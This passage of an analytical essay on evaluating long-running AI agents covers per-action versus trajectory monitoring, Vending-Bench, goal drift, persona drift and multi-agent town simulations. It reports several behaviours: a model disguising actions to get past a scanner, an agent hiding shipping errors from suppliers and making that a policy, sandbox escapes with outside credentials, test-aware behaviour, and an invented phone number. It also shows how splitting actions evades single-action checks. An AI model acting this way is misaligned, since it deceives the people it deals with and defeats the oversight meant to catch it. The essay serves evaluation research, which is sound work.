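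OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. This is a failure of state persistence, and high goal persistence makes it more dangerous because the agent keeps pursuing the task after losing track of an instruction that limited how it should do it. When OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions better, it stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI doesn't say how quickly memory for instructions declined or how often the model broke its limits, so we can't tell from its account how common these failures are.

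### Why acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable outcome

In another case, OpenAI's model noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to the problem it was working on. It tried to recover them from the system that ran the evaluation, but an automatic scanner blocked the attempt. The model then disguised what it was doing to get around the scanner, and stated this purpose both to the user and in its reasoning.

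The scanner looked at one action at a time. A control of this kind applies some rule, ok(a), to each action and lets the run continue as long as every action passes:

ok(a₁) and ok(a₂) and … and ok(aₙ)

Whether the outcome of a run is acceptable depends on all its actions together and on their order. Judging each action separately gives the same result as judging the whole run only if every problem with the run is visible in at least one individual action.

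Checking each action separately is often not enough to prevent harm. Suppose an agent has permission to read a customer list, compress files and email people outside the company. Banning any of these actions would get in the way of legitimate work, but if the agent compresses the customer list and emails it to an outsider, it leaks the customers' data. Similarly, an agent that needs approval to spend more than $100 can spend $4,500 without asking anyone by making fifty purchases of $90.

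Earlier events can also change what an action means. An agent that connects to a server by a second route is doing routine maintenance if the first route has broken down, but it is engaging in evasion if an administrator has closed the first route to keep it out. A reviewer who sees only the second connection can't tell which happened.

A test that scores single actions can therefore rate every step of a run as acceptable even when the run ends in a data leak. Adding more single-action items won't help. The evaluator has to score the whole sequence by asking what it was leading to and whether anyone with authority would have agreed to that outcome. OpenAI's new monitor does roughly this during use. It reads the trajectory as it develops and can pause the session and alert the user.

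This is separate from the length of the test. The leak in the example takes three actions, so a very short test could reveal it if the evaluator scored all three together. Long runs give an agent more actions to combine and more chances to learn what a control fails to detect, but an evaluator who scores a three-week run one action at a time will still miss the leak.

Checks on single actions are still useful. When OpenAI later replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, its new safeguards caught considerably more than before but missed a few incidents that OpenAI judged low in severity. In one of them, the model's commands kept hanging, and it tried to end every process it had permission to end, but the attempt timed out. A simple check could have caught this because the fault was in a single command.

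### Vending-Bench

Backlund and Petersson (2025), the founders of Andon Labs, designed *Vending-Bench* to be hard because of its length. The agent runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a daily fee of $2. It has to order goods, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each of these jobs is easy, and the benchmark tests whether the agent can keep doing them.

The agent can email wholesalers, search the web, and check its stock and bank balance. For physical jobs such as restocking, it instructs a second agent that stands in for a human worker. Each tool call moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next day. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, drawing on real information about the companies. A formula calculates customer purchases from each product's reference price, base level of sales and sensitivity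 to price, and adjusts them for the weather, the day of the week, the month and the range of goods on offer.

At each step the agent receives only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. It can save anything older in a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries or a searchable database. A run lasts 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours of real time. The score is the agent's net worth at the end: its cash, any cash still in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price.

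The scores from February 2025 are out of date, but the differences between runs of the same model are still informative. Every model had runs that derailed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, $2,218 over five runs, followed by OpenAI's o3-mini with $907. One person who spent five hours on the task earned $844. Yet only three of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five runs increased its net worth, at least one made no sales, and the worst ended with $476.

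Most derailments began with the same small mistake. A supplier's email would give the date on which an order should arrive, and on the morning of that date the agent would treat the goods as delivered. They often came later in the day, so the second agent reported that it had nothing to stock. Waiting a few hours or checking the inventory again would have solved the problem, but agents responded in very different ways:

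- In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed. When the $2 fee continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime, and then refused to go on.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It sent legal threats every day, with deadlines that shrank from thirty days to one second.
- o3-mini began to describe its tool calls in words without making them, and made no further calls in the remaining 1,300 or so messages.
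- Gemini 2.0 Flash announced that its business had failed, but hundreds of messages later it noticed the date on a delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

A false belief about a delivery led one agent to give up and another to keep going long after its demands had become pointless. In both runs, the harm came from the persistence of that belief. Whether the agent checked its stock again seems to have mattered more than how persistently it pursued its goal.

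Backlund and Petersson concluded that growing input length alone can't explain the agents' failures. For nine models, they compared the average day on which sales stopped with the average day on which the 30,000-token context window filled up, and found a correlation of only 0.167. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its window filled up.

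That conclusion seems right, but the correlation is poor support for it. With nine data points, its 95% interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.75. It also depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose sales stopped 86 days before its window filled, and leaving that model out raises the correlation to 0.81. Even that wouldn't show that full windows cause failures, because an agent that does less each day will take longer both to fill its window and to fail. Better evidence comes from an experiment that gave GPT-4o mini a window of 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens. The model performed worse with the larger windows, and still declined with the smallest one. Saving information also didn't guarantee that an agent would use it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day but never retrieved one.

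The mistake about deliveries can occur with the first order, so a short test of perhaps twenty actions, with an order that arrives in the afternoon, would probably have exposed it. The long run also showed that agents rarely recovered from the mistake, and that the one described above took hundreds of messages to do so.

### Vending-Bench 2 and its current results

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* keeps the vending machine and the $500, but runs for 365 simulated days. The score is now the final bank balance, usually averaged over five runs per model. Suppliers may overcharge or try to swap the goods, deliveries can be late, trusted suppliers can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and produces 60 to 100 million tokens of output. Andon Labs' own rough estimate, given by Petersson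 (2026) in the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, is that its test lasts ten to a hundred times longer than some other long agent tests.

The newest Vending-Bench standings come from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese outlet's report of 15 November. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with an average of $16,484, about three times Gemini 3 Pro's early record, and GPT-6 Astra is second with $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports an average of $14,428 over six runs for GPT-6 Sol. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

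The best agents no longer seem to derail as the 2025 models did. Andon Labs says they use their tools at a steady rate all year. GPT-6 Astra's margin of error is about $1,100, or 7% of its score. The 2025 derailments are therefore evidence of how agents can fail over a long run, but they poorly describe how the current leaders usually perform.

An agent can end with a high bank balance and still fail in ways the balance doesn't show. Grok 4.7 earned $10,537, but at some point it began concealing from suppliers that they had shipped an order twice. It then wrote this into its notes as a policy. Because the notes persisted, a decision that might have affected only one shipment became a rule for later ones. Andon Labs found this by reading the agent's reasoning, notes and emails.

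The score can also reflect how the agent regards the test. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628. 新智元 reports that Andon Labs found the model had recognised the benchmark and recalled details from the paper about it. It suspected that supplier failures and customer complaints were set-ups, and it placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts. Andon Labs thinks this caution only partly explains the weak result.

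### Fifty attempts at a blocked step

Suppose an agent has to upload a file, the server rejects it, and the agent tries fifty times over three hours. An evaluator can't tell from the number of attempts alone whether the agent was being diligent, was caught in a loop or was ignoring a limit. The evaluator would also need to know why the server rejected the file, what changed between attempts and what the agent had been told.

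| Evidence | Useful diligence | Loop | Disregard of a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of the block | A fault that may clear or that the agent can fix | A fault that repetition can't fix | Somebody's decision to forbid the step |
| Changes between attempts | The agent uses what the last failure revealed, or waits for a reason | Few or none that matter | The agent looks for ways past the barrier |
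| Information in the context | Nothing that forbids another attempt | Often a false belief that the agent hasn't checked | The limit, or a refusal that makes it plain |
| Response to a clear refusal | It stops or asks for permission | It carries on as before | It tries another route |

Repeating an action can be reasonable. The repeated checks in the App Store run were expensive, but Apple's review was going to end at some point. If an agent doesn't know whether a block is temporary, each failure should make it less confident that another attempt will work. Suppose it starts with a 50% estimate that the block is temporary, and each attempt at a temporary block has a 20% chance of success. The probability that the block is temporary falls to about 10% after ten failures and about 1% after twenty. A diligent agent would change its approach or ask for help long before its fiftieth identical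 attempt.

To tell whether an agent disregarded a limit or forgot it, evaluators need to check its context. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. The same rule would work for limits. If the instruction forbidding the upload had dropped out of the context by the thirtieth attempt, the agent forgot it. If the instruction was still there and the agent reasoned about how to avoid it, the agent disregarded it. Cases in between will be harder to classify, since an agent can also overlook an instruction that is still in its context.

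A short test built around the obstacle could supply most of this evidence. The evaluator can repeat the same task with a temporary fault, a permanent fault and an explicit refusal, and compare the agent's responses. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 bounded scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Evaluators can easily detect differences this large without running an agent for weeks.

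The test would need to give the agent enough time. OpenAI's model took an hour to find a weakness, so a ten-minute test of the same obstacle would have shown it staying inside the sandbox. Evaluators should record when an agent stops trying, and mark the result as unknown if it was still trying when time ran out.

A low escape rate may also depend on the agent recognising the test, because a sealed sandbox with one conspicuous obstacle is the sort of place where it might suspect one. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced suspicions of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that offered a shortcut, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. With that line added, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of runs, down from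 34%, while Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

For the fifty uploads, a short test would probably have been enough to identify a loop. It would probably also have identified disregard of a limit, provided the test ran for an hour or more and the agent believed the work was real. We would learn less from it about an agent that meets the refusal at its two-thousandth action, when it may no longer remember the instruction that explains the refusal. To cover that case, the evaluator would have to put the refusal late in a long run, or start the short test with the history from such a run.

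## How behaviour changes with experience during a run

Suppose an agent accepts a refusal at its tenth action but looks for a way around a similar one at its two-thousandth. Something in the run may have changed its behaviour. But the agent may also have chosen differently by chance, or the later refusal may have come with a vaguer explanation.

Adaptation is a change in behaviour caused by what the agent experiences during the run. Drift is adaptation or decay that moves behaviour away from the instructions or norms the agent started with. A shop agent that learns which supplier replies fastest has adapted without drifting. If it learns that nobody checks its discounts and starts to exceed its discount limit, it has drifted. It has also drifted if it exceeds the limit because the limit dropped out of its context, but this is decay, since the agent has learned nothing.

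### Separating adaptation from chance and from a changed environment

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so two runs from the same starting point soon diverge. If the shop agent offers a customer 5% off on its first day and 20% off on its tenth, chance is one possible explanation, and testing each explanation requires a different comparison.

| Possible explanation | Comparison that tests it | Result that would support it |
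|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Run several copies from the same state | The copies offer anything from 5% to 20% |
| A changed environment | Send the first day's request to the agent on day ten | The agent offers 5% again |
| Adaptation | Send the day-ten request to copies with and without the history | Copies with the history offer 20%, and copies without it offer 5% |
| Drift | Check the new behaviour against the original instructions | The instructions capped discounts at 10% |

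These comparisons need a fair number of copies. If six of ten copies with the history offer the large discount and three of ten without it do, a difference at least that large would occur about 37% of the time even if the history had no effect.

Removing the history also shortens the input and may take away facts the agent needs, such as the price list, so the agent's experience isn't the only thing that changes. A stricter comparison replaces the history with irrelevant text of the same length. Holding the environment fixed has a drawback too, because an agent can change its own environment. For example, early discounts may attract customers who ask for bigger ones, and an evaluator who sends the same request every day won't observe this.

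### How a model with fixed weights can change

A model's weights, the numbers that training sets, normally stay the same during a run. One can write a step of the run as

aₜ ~ π(a | cₜ)

cₜ₊₁ = u(cₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

Here cₜ is the context at step t, π is the model, which draws the action aₜ, and oₜ is what the agent observes afterwards. The scaffold's rule u builds the next context from cₜ, aₜ and oₜ. Since π and u stay fixed, a change in behaviour must come from changes in the context or in the tools and files that turn an action into an effect.

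The simplest way an agent's behaviour changes during a run is through its growing context. Everything the agent has done so far becomes part of its input, and language models tend to continue patterns they find there. The agent's notes work more slowly, and can shape a decision weeks after they were written. On Vending-Bench 2, for example, Grok 4.7 concealed a single shipping error and then turned concealment into a policy through its notes.

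Many scaffolds summarise old history, which can drop instructions. "Email the customers, but never before nine" might survive only as "email the customers". An agent can also build its own tools. If it writes a faulty pricing script on the second day and runs it every morning, it will keep making the same mistake. Feedback can also change behaviour, since an agent that sees which actions raised a score or earned praise may repeat them.

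An evaluator who wants to remove an agent's memory therefore has to decide which parts to remove, because clearing the context leaves the notes and the pricing script in place.

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) separates the effect of losing an instruction from the effect of a long run. Each agent got its persona from a system prompt, the standing instructions that a scaffold places before a conversation. When the prompt was present on every turn, none of 20 sessions failed. In one condition without the prompt, ten sessions resumed after a single "heartbeat", an automatic check-in with no person involved. All ten failed, and in eight of them the agent visibly dissociated itself from its persona. When a conversation rich in the persona came before the break, none of 20 sessions showed this dissociation, even without the prompt. Increasing the number of repeated exchanges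 from 1 to 15 did not make failure more likely.

With no failures in 20 sessions, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, but the contrast with ten failures out of ten is clear enough. A persona may slip on the third day of a deployment because the scaffold dropped the system prompt. If so, a test of a few turns would reproduce the failure. The evaluator would need to check who the agent says it is as well as how it acts, since some agents went back to acting like the persona without identifying as it.

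### Balancing tasks that turn into maximisation

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026), in *BioBlue*, looked for behavioural change in tasks so simple that difficulty could hardly explain a failure. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models that are now old, in ten trials of 100 steps per model. At each step the model saw the full history of its observations, actions and rewards, and replied with one or two whole numbers. There were four tasks:

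- harvest potatoes from a stock that regrows faster when more of it remains;
- keep one bodily level near a target while random changes push it up and down;
- keep two such levels near their targets;
- divide up to ten units per step between two totals, where each further unit is worth less and a penalty grows with the imbalance between them.

Both models mostly succeeded with a single level. With two levels, both showed a pattern of driving one level far past its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini behaved sensibly for about 40 steps and then kept adding to a level that was already too high, until it was more than 200 units above a target with a tolerance of ten. In another, the model raised its consumption by five units at almost every step and ended nearly 11,000 units over its target. By the task's formulas, its action at step 99 earned a reward of 325 and a penalty of almost 110,000.

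The task with two totals produced similar behaviour. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into the same total from step 11 onwards and finished with 1,076 in one and 154 in the other. Under the scoring formulas, it earned less than one point for the last harvest and received a penalty of 460 for the imbalance. The model was therefore losing heavily by the scores it was shown, rather than exploiting a loophole in the scoring. Adding a sentence to the prompt about the benefit of balance reduced the failures but did not eliminate them.

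GPT-4o mini began the potato task well by letting the stock reach its maximum of 20, but then harvested too little. It settled into a cycle of taking two, three and four potatoes, when it could have taken five at every step without shrinking the stock.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose report that some trials went well throughout, but that in many others the models behaved sensibly for tens of steps before going wrong. They don't give an overall rate at which correct behaviour turned into runaway maximisation, and their tables contain selected examples, so the study shows that the failure occurs in these models but not how common it is.

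The failure also starts at different points in the examples. In the task with two levels, the annotated maximisation begins anywhere from step 8 to step 67. In the task with two totals, the models abandoned one total within a dozen steps. A test of a hundred replies, each one or two numbers long, is short by most standards, so observing these failures depends more on repeated steps with feedback than on days of running.

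Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer four possible explanations:

- The models may copy the pattern of their own recent actions.
- They may fall back on maximising when they are unsure.
- Training that simply adds rewards together may favour putting everything into one objective.
- Long repetition may shift the models' internal activations towards more erratic behaviour.

Copying fits the trial in which consumption rose by five again and again, but it doesn't explain why the rise began.

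The study lacks a run with the memory removed. Pihlakas and Kuriakose point out that the tasks can be solved without any history, so an evaluator could show the model only the rules and the current levels. If the model still consumed more when a level was already 12 units too high, the history would not be the cause. If it stopped doing so, that would be good evidence for copying or for some other effect of the accumulated record. Without this comparison, the study shows that behaviour changed during the run, but not whether experience caused the change.

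### Goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, made comparisons of this kind. Their agent manages an investment fund in a simulated stock market. Its system prompt tells it either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions, while emails and news articles argue for the opposite goal without ever ordering the agent to change. The drift score is

GD = max(0, φ_b − φ_e)

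Here φ_b is the share of the available budget that an undisturbed agent invests in line with its goal, and φ_e is the same share for an agent under pressure. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2. The score uses the undisturbed run as a baseline because an agent may invest imperfectly even without pressure. Arike and colleagues ran each setting with 20 random seeds.

All four models, from GPT-4o mini to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was emissions. Drift fell significantly in every case when the prompt also told the agent that this was its only goal and that it should ignore the other one.

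In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a means to an end and then return to cutting emissions. Longer profit phases led to more drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, although it sometimes failed to sell a few of the old ones.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Nearly all the drift scores fell sharply, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. They then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its own replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these random replies, which suggests that agents copy what they appear to have done before. Most of the correlations behind this second result were not statistically significant,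 and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

Newer models drift much less in this market. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B under the same kind of pressure for 30 steps. Apart from GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, none drifted beyond minor fluctuations. This result offers limited reassurance, because Arike and colleagues had already warned that their market was too simple for comparing later models.

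Menon and colleagues then started the newer models from a worse history, a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from the goal for 30 steps. Each model continued that run for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before acting usually identified the correct goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently held to the goal. Every model continued the same run, so their ranking might have been different with another bad history.

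Some of what Menon and colleagues count as drift looks more like neglect. In the longest version of their experiment with a change of goal, models put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they already held. Arike and colleagues had found the same asymmetry in older models. Menon and colleagues count the failure to sell as drift because the prompt said that the whole budget included existing holdings. When they left that sentence out, GPT-5-mini did markedly worse, so an unclear instruction can also cause behaviour that looks like drift.

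A model's own earlier behaviour can have the same effect. In another test, models pursued profit for 15 steps before researchers edited their system prompts to require lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models switched at once.

The effect also depends on the setting. Menon and colleagues built a hospital task in which agents order a queue of emergency patients by insurance status, against pressure to put the sickest first. Most models recovered from GPT-4o mini's history much better there than in the stock market task. The hospital task had simpler choices, different run lengths and different values at stake, so it is unclear which of these explains the better recovery.

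The takeover runs revealed this sort of drift in only ten steps, while a 30-step run from a clean start did not. A short test can therefore reveal it if the test starts from the right history. An evaluator has good reason to add such a test for any agent that will inherit unfinished work, for instance when a company replaces its model halfway through a project.

### Persona and memory

An AI companion has to keep a steady character and remember the person it talks to. It could do either without the other, so a single "consistency" score would not show which had failed. ANCHOR, a benchmark from July 2026 by Venkit and colleagues, tests companions over 2,008 conversations, with 27 personas, nine interaction schedules and three memory set-ups. *RealCompanion* (2026) reports that trajectory accuracy averages 44.4%, while recall of the user's state is close to the 25% expected from guessing among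 four options. None of the memory set-ups solved either problem.

We know what score guessing would get on recall, so that figure is easier to interpret than the 44.4%, which has no comparable baseline. Storing more of a conversation doesn't seem to help if the companion doesn't find and use the right part, as with the unused summaries on Vending-Bench. Neither average shows whether a companion got worse with experience, because that would require comparing its scores early and late in the same relationship.

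*Persistent Personas?* (2025) tests models with and without a persona as dialogues get longer. Fidelity to the persona fell over time, in knowledge, style and staying in character, and it fell further when the dialogue had a task to complete. In dialogues with a task, the quality of answers to general instructions rose and then declined, whether or not the model had a persona. An evaluator who had tested only the models with personas might have blamed the persona for a decline that also happens without one.

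### When experience helps and when it misleads

Agents can also improve during a run. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond Final Scores* using AutoResearchEval, a set of 36 tasks. Each task gives an agent 2 to 12 hours of elapsed time to improve a technical artefact, such as a model or program. A scoring program then rates the result from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting version and an expert's solution. Seven models attempted each task three times, for a total of 756 runs, and kept a journal of their experiments.

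Chance mattered a good deal in these runs. The gap between the best and worst models was 0.237 on average score but only 0.122 when Li and colleagues counted the best of three attempts. Weaker models could often find a good solution, but less reliably. Comparing one early run with one late run would therefore give little evidence of whether an agent had learned anything.

Li and colleagues used controlled comparisons to isolate the effect of experience. Experience within a task usually improved the next solution because the agent kept what had worked. Sometimes, though, the agent also kept a wrong conclusion or went on refining a mediocre approach instead of looking for a better one. Experience from other tasks raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score by 0.093, about two-fifths of the gap between the best and worst models. It lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score by 0.017, a drop small enough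 that chance may partly explain it.

Li and colleagues measured how well agents kept their best result and recovered after a change that made things worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.920 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.858, so Gemini was not generally poor at using feedback. Responding to feedback on the current task and applying lessons from an old one seem to be different skills, although this comparison covers only two models. Agents were worst at keeping their gains when they developed machine-learning models, even though nearly all their changes ran correctly.

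An evaluation that resets the agent after every task would miss these effects. It would underrate DeepSeek-V4-Pro for jobs where experience builds up, and it might slightly overrate Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### What a 45-minute test of the App Store agent would have shown

In the App Store run, the agent adapted usefully but also had a failure of memory. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold called OpenClaw, built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple's decision came ten days later. Kapoor and colleagues report that partway through the wait, the agent began saving tokens without being prompted, by delegating its status checks to subagents and keeping shorter daily memory files.

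The agent's running cost fell from $35 to $3 an hour. Ten days of checking would have cost $8,400 at the original rate, but actually cost about $975. If both rates were steady, the agent must have switched to the lower one roughly eight hours into the wait.

The agent's switch to delegating the checks looks like adaptation without drift, because the agent found a more efficient way to do the same job. With only one run, we can't be sure that experience prompted the change. Another copy might have delegated the checks from the start or not at all.

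The agent lost track of the credentials for its Apple developer account. After asking for help, it found a stored key and resumed checking without signing in again. So it still knew how to get access but had forgotten that it already had the credentials. Shorter memory files save money but risk this kind of lapse. It isn't clear that they caused this one.

In the phone number case, by contrast, the agent entered a number reserved for use in fiction instead of asking for help. Kapoor and colleagues had told it that this was an evaluation and that they would count avoidable requests for help. That may have encouraged it to make up a number, which didn't require long experience.

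| Event | When it happened | Would a 45-minute test have shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented phone number | While filling in Apple's forms | Yes, if someone read the log |
| A sound switch in the app that did nothing | While building the app | Yes, if someone tried the switch |
| Forgotten credentials | While monitoring the review | Probably not |
| Cheaper way of checking | Partway through the review | No |

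The phone number incident was arguably the agent's most worrying behaviour, and it happened within the first hour. The forgotten credentials and the simpler checks depended on the wait, but perhaps not on its ten-day length. A simulated review queue could have the agent make the same number of checks in a few hours. If it still forgot the credentials, the amount of history would be a more likely cause than the passage of time.

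## How behaviour depends on other agents and people

The App Store agent worked mostly alone, as did nearly every agent described so far. Many deployed agents instead answer customers, bargain with suppliers and share chat channels with agents from other companies. What those people and agents do becomes part of the agent's own history. An agent could pass every test it takes alone, even long ones, and still fail when it interacts with others.

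### A difference of differences

An interaction effect is a case in which the effect of one factor depends on another. In this field the factors are usually the model and its surroundings. Let r(A, 1) be the rate at which model A breaks rules in surroundings 1. For two models and two sets of surroundings, the interaction effect is

I = [r(A, 1) − r(B, 1)] − [r(A, 2) − r(B, 2)]

Each bracket is the difference between the models in one setting, so I is a difference of differences. If I is zero, the gap between the models is the same in both settings, so an evaluator only needs to measure it in one. If I is large, the model that is safer in one setting may be the more dangerous one in the other.

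Researchers often use "interaction" loosely for anything that happens in a group, including at least two other patterns, independent failure and contagion. Ten agents that each have an independent 3% chance of failing have a 26% chance of producing at least one failure, even if they never communicate. In contagion, one agent adopts another's behaviour or belief. The rates in this table are invented to show how the patterns differ.

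| What happens in the group | Model A, alone and in the group | Model B, alone and in the group | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents fail independently | 1%, 1% | 3%, 3% | 0 |
| Contagion raises every rate equally | 1%, 5% | 3%, 7% | 0 |
| Company affects the models differently | 1%, 5% | 3%, 2% | −5 points |

Contagion produces an interaction effect only if some models pick up the behaviour from other agents more readily than others. The result can also depend on whether failure rates are compared by difference or by ratio, so it is worth checking both. If the presence of other agents doubles model A's failure rate from 1% to 2% and model B's from 3% to 6%, the gap grows from two percentage points to four, but model B still fails three times as often as model A.

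An evaluator needs all four rates to calculate I, but most studies of agent groups report only one or two. Anthropic, for example, gave 45 agents a shared forum and the same prompt to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, and compared them with agents working independently. This kind of comparison can show whether a forum helps a given model, but evaluators would need to test a second model to learn whether the benefit depends on the model.

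### Emergence World's five towns

The simulated town Emergence World comes closer to supplying all four rates. Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of it with ten agents each. Four of the towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The roles, rules, tools and starting resources were the same in all five.

Each town has more than 40 places, such as a library and a police station, and its agents have over 120 tools for activities including moving about, talking, writing blogs and voting. Some tools work only in certain places. The agents keep a record of events, a diary and a list of relationships, and they receive live weather and news. An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits, and each agent starts with three. The regular way to earn more is to present recent achievements to the other agents, who vote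 on who deserves a grant. Agents can also give each other credits or steal them. A proposal supported by 70% of the agents can amend the town's constitution, or add or remove an agent.

Akkil and colleagues call the 15 days real time in one part of their paper and simulated time in another. The town's clock follows New York time and the logs cover 17 calendar dates, so real days seem more likely.

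The crimes in the table are successful punches, thefts and acts of arson. The counts come from a company post by Akkil and colleagues, and most of the voting results come from their paper.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | A moderate number, 55–85% in favour |
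| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 | Few proposals before the agents died |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | None, although agents made proposals |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Many, with approval close to 55% |

Crime and survival are less closely linked than they appear from the Grok town alone. Agents have no tool for killing one another, so they can die only by running out of energy or losing a vote. Theft may have hastened deaths in the Grok town by taking credits that victims needed to recharge, but the Gemini town had far more crimes and no deaths. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes, partly because they did so little, and they died because they neglected the actions that would have kept them alive.

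Akkil and colleagues treat approval above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping, and put the Claude town in that range. The voting rule may partly explain the high approval rate. The proposer counts as a vote in favour, so a proposal passes automatically once six others support it. The Claude town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, which suggests that voting usually ended before the last few agents had voted. Six agents still had to agree each time, and they did so with very little recorded dissent. The town also recorded no crimes, but its agents told more confirmed lies than those in any other town, so the absence of crime doesn't mean the town was honest.

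Akkil and colleagues work for Emergence AI, a company that builds agents. They end their post by arguing that future agents will need formally verified safety architectures, because training alone can't reliably constrain them. The company may therefore have a commercial interest in results that make training look insufficient. It has released the prompts and logs, so others can check the analysis.

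### Grok's violation rate in mixed company

The mixed town had three Grok agents, three Gemini agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. Akkil and colleagues calculated violations as a percentage of each model's actions.

| Model | Rate in its single-model town | Rate in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
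| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

In the single-model towns, Grok's rate exceeds GPT-5-mini's by 4.2 percentage points. In the mixed town it is 0.1 points lower. The interaction effect is

I = (4.6 − 0.4) − (0.4 − 0.5) = 4.2 + 0.1 = 4.3 percentage points

The ratio also falls, from more than 11 to slightly below 1, so the effect doesn't depend on the choice of scale. An evaluator who had seen only the single-model towns would have judged Grok much more dangerous than the other model, and would have been wrong about the mixed town.

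Nearly all of this comes from the fall in Grok's rate. At 4.6%, its three agents would have committed about 105 violations in their 2,277 actions in the mixed town, but they committed ten. Simple contagion would have raised the rate, because these agents lived alongside Gemini agents that committed 219 violations. The 0.1-point reversal means very little. GPT-5-mini committed only five violations in roughly a thousand actions in the mixed town, and two fewer would have put its rate below Grok's.

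Akkil and colleagues explain the fall by "normative suppression", meaning that a mostly law-abiding population restrained the Grok agents. Retaliation could explain it equally well. In the Grok town, one agent punched another on the first day and the victim hit back at once. Theft and threats followed within 90 minutes, and by the end of the day five agents had committed violations. An agent that hits back when hit will look violent among others like itself and peaceful among agents that never start a fight, even if its norms stay the same.

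The design makes it hard to tell these explanations apart or to be sure how large the effect is. In the single-model condition, each run has ten Grok agents or ten GPT-5-mini agents, so the two models are never surrounded by the same agents. A cleaner experiment would put one Grok agent among nine Claude agents, then one GPT-5-mini agent among the same nine, and repeat both with nine Gemini agents. This would measure both models' rates in the same two settings.

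The results also come from one representative run of each town. Akkil and colleagues say they ran each configuration several times and that the broad outcomes were consistent while the numbers varied. They don't report by how much, so we can't put a margin of error on the 4.3 points. Thousands of actions in one run can't substitute for more runs, because one punch can lead to many others.

The two rates also cover different periods. All the agents in the Grok town died within about four days, so its rate describes a population that was short of energy and fighting from the start. The rate for Grok agents in the mixed town may cover a much longer period, including quiet stretches after other agents had died. Comparing both towns over the same first four days would remove this problem. Deaths also make the mixed town's crime curve harder to interpret. The curve rises steeply and then levels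 off. Akkil and colleagues suggest in their paper that the agents may have developed some restraint, but their company post links the levelling off to the deaths of seven agents.

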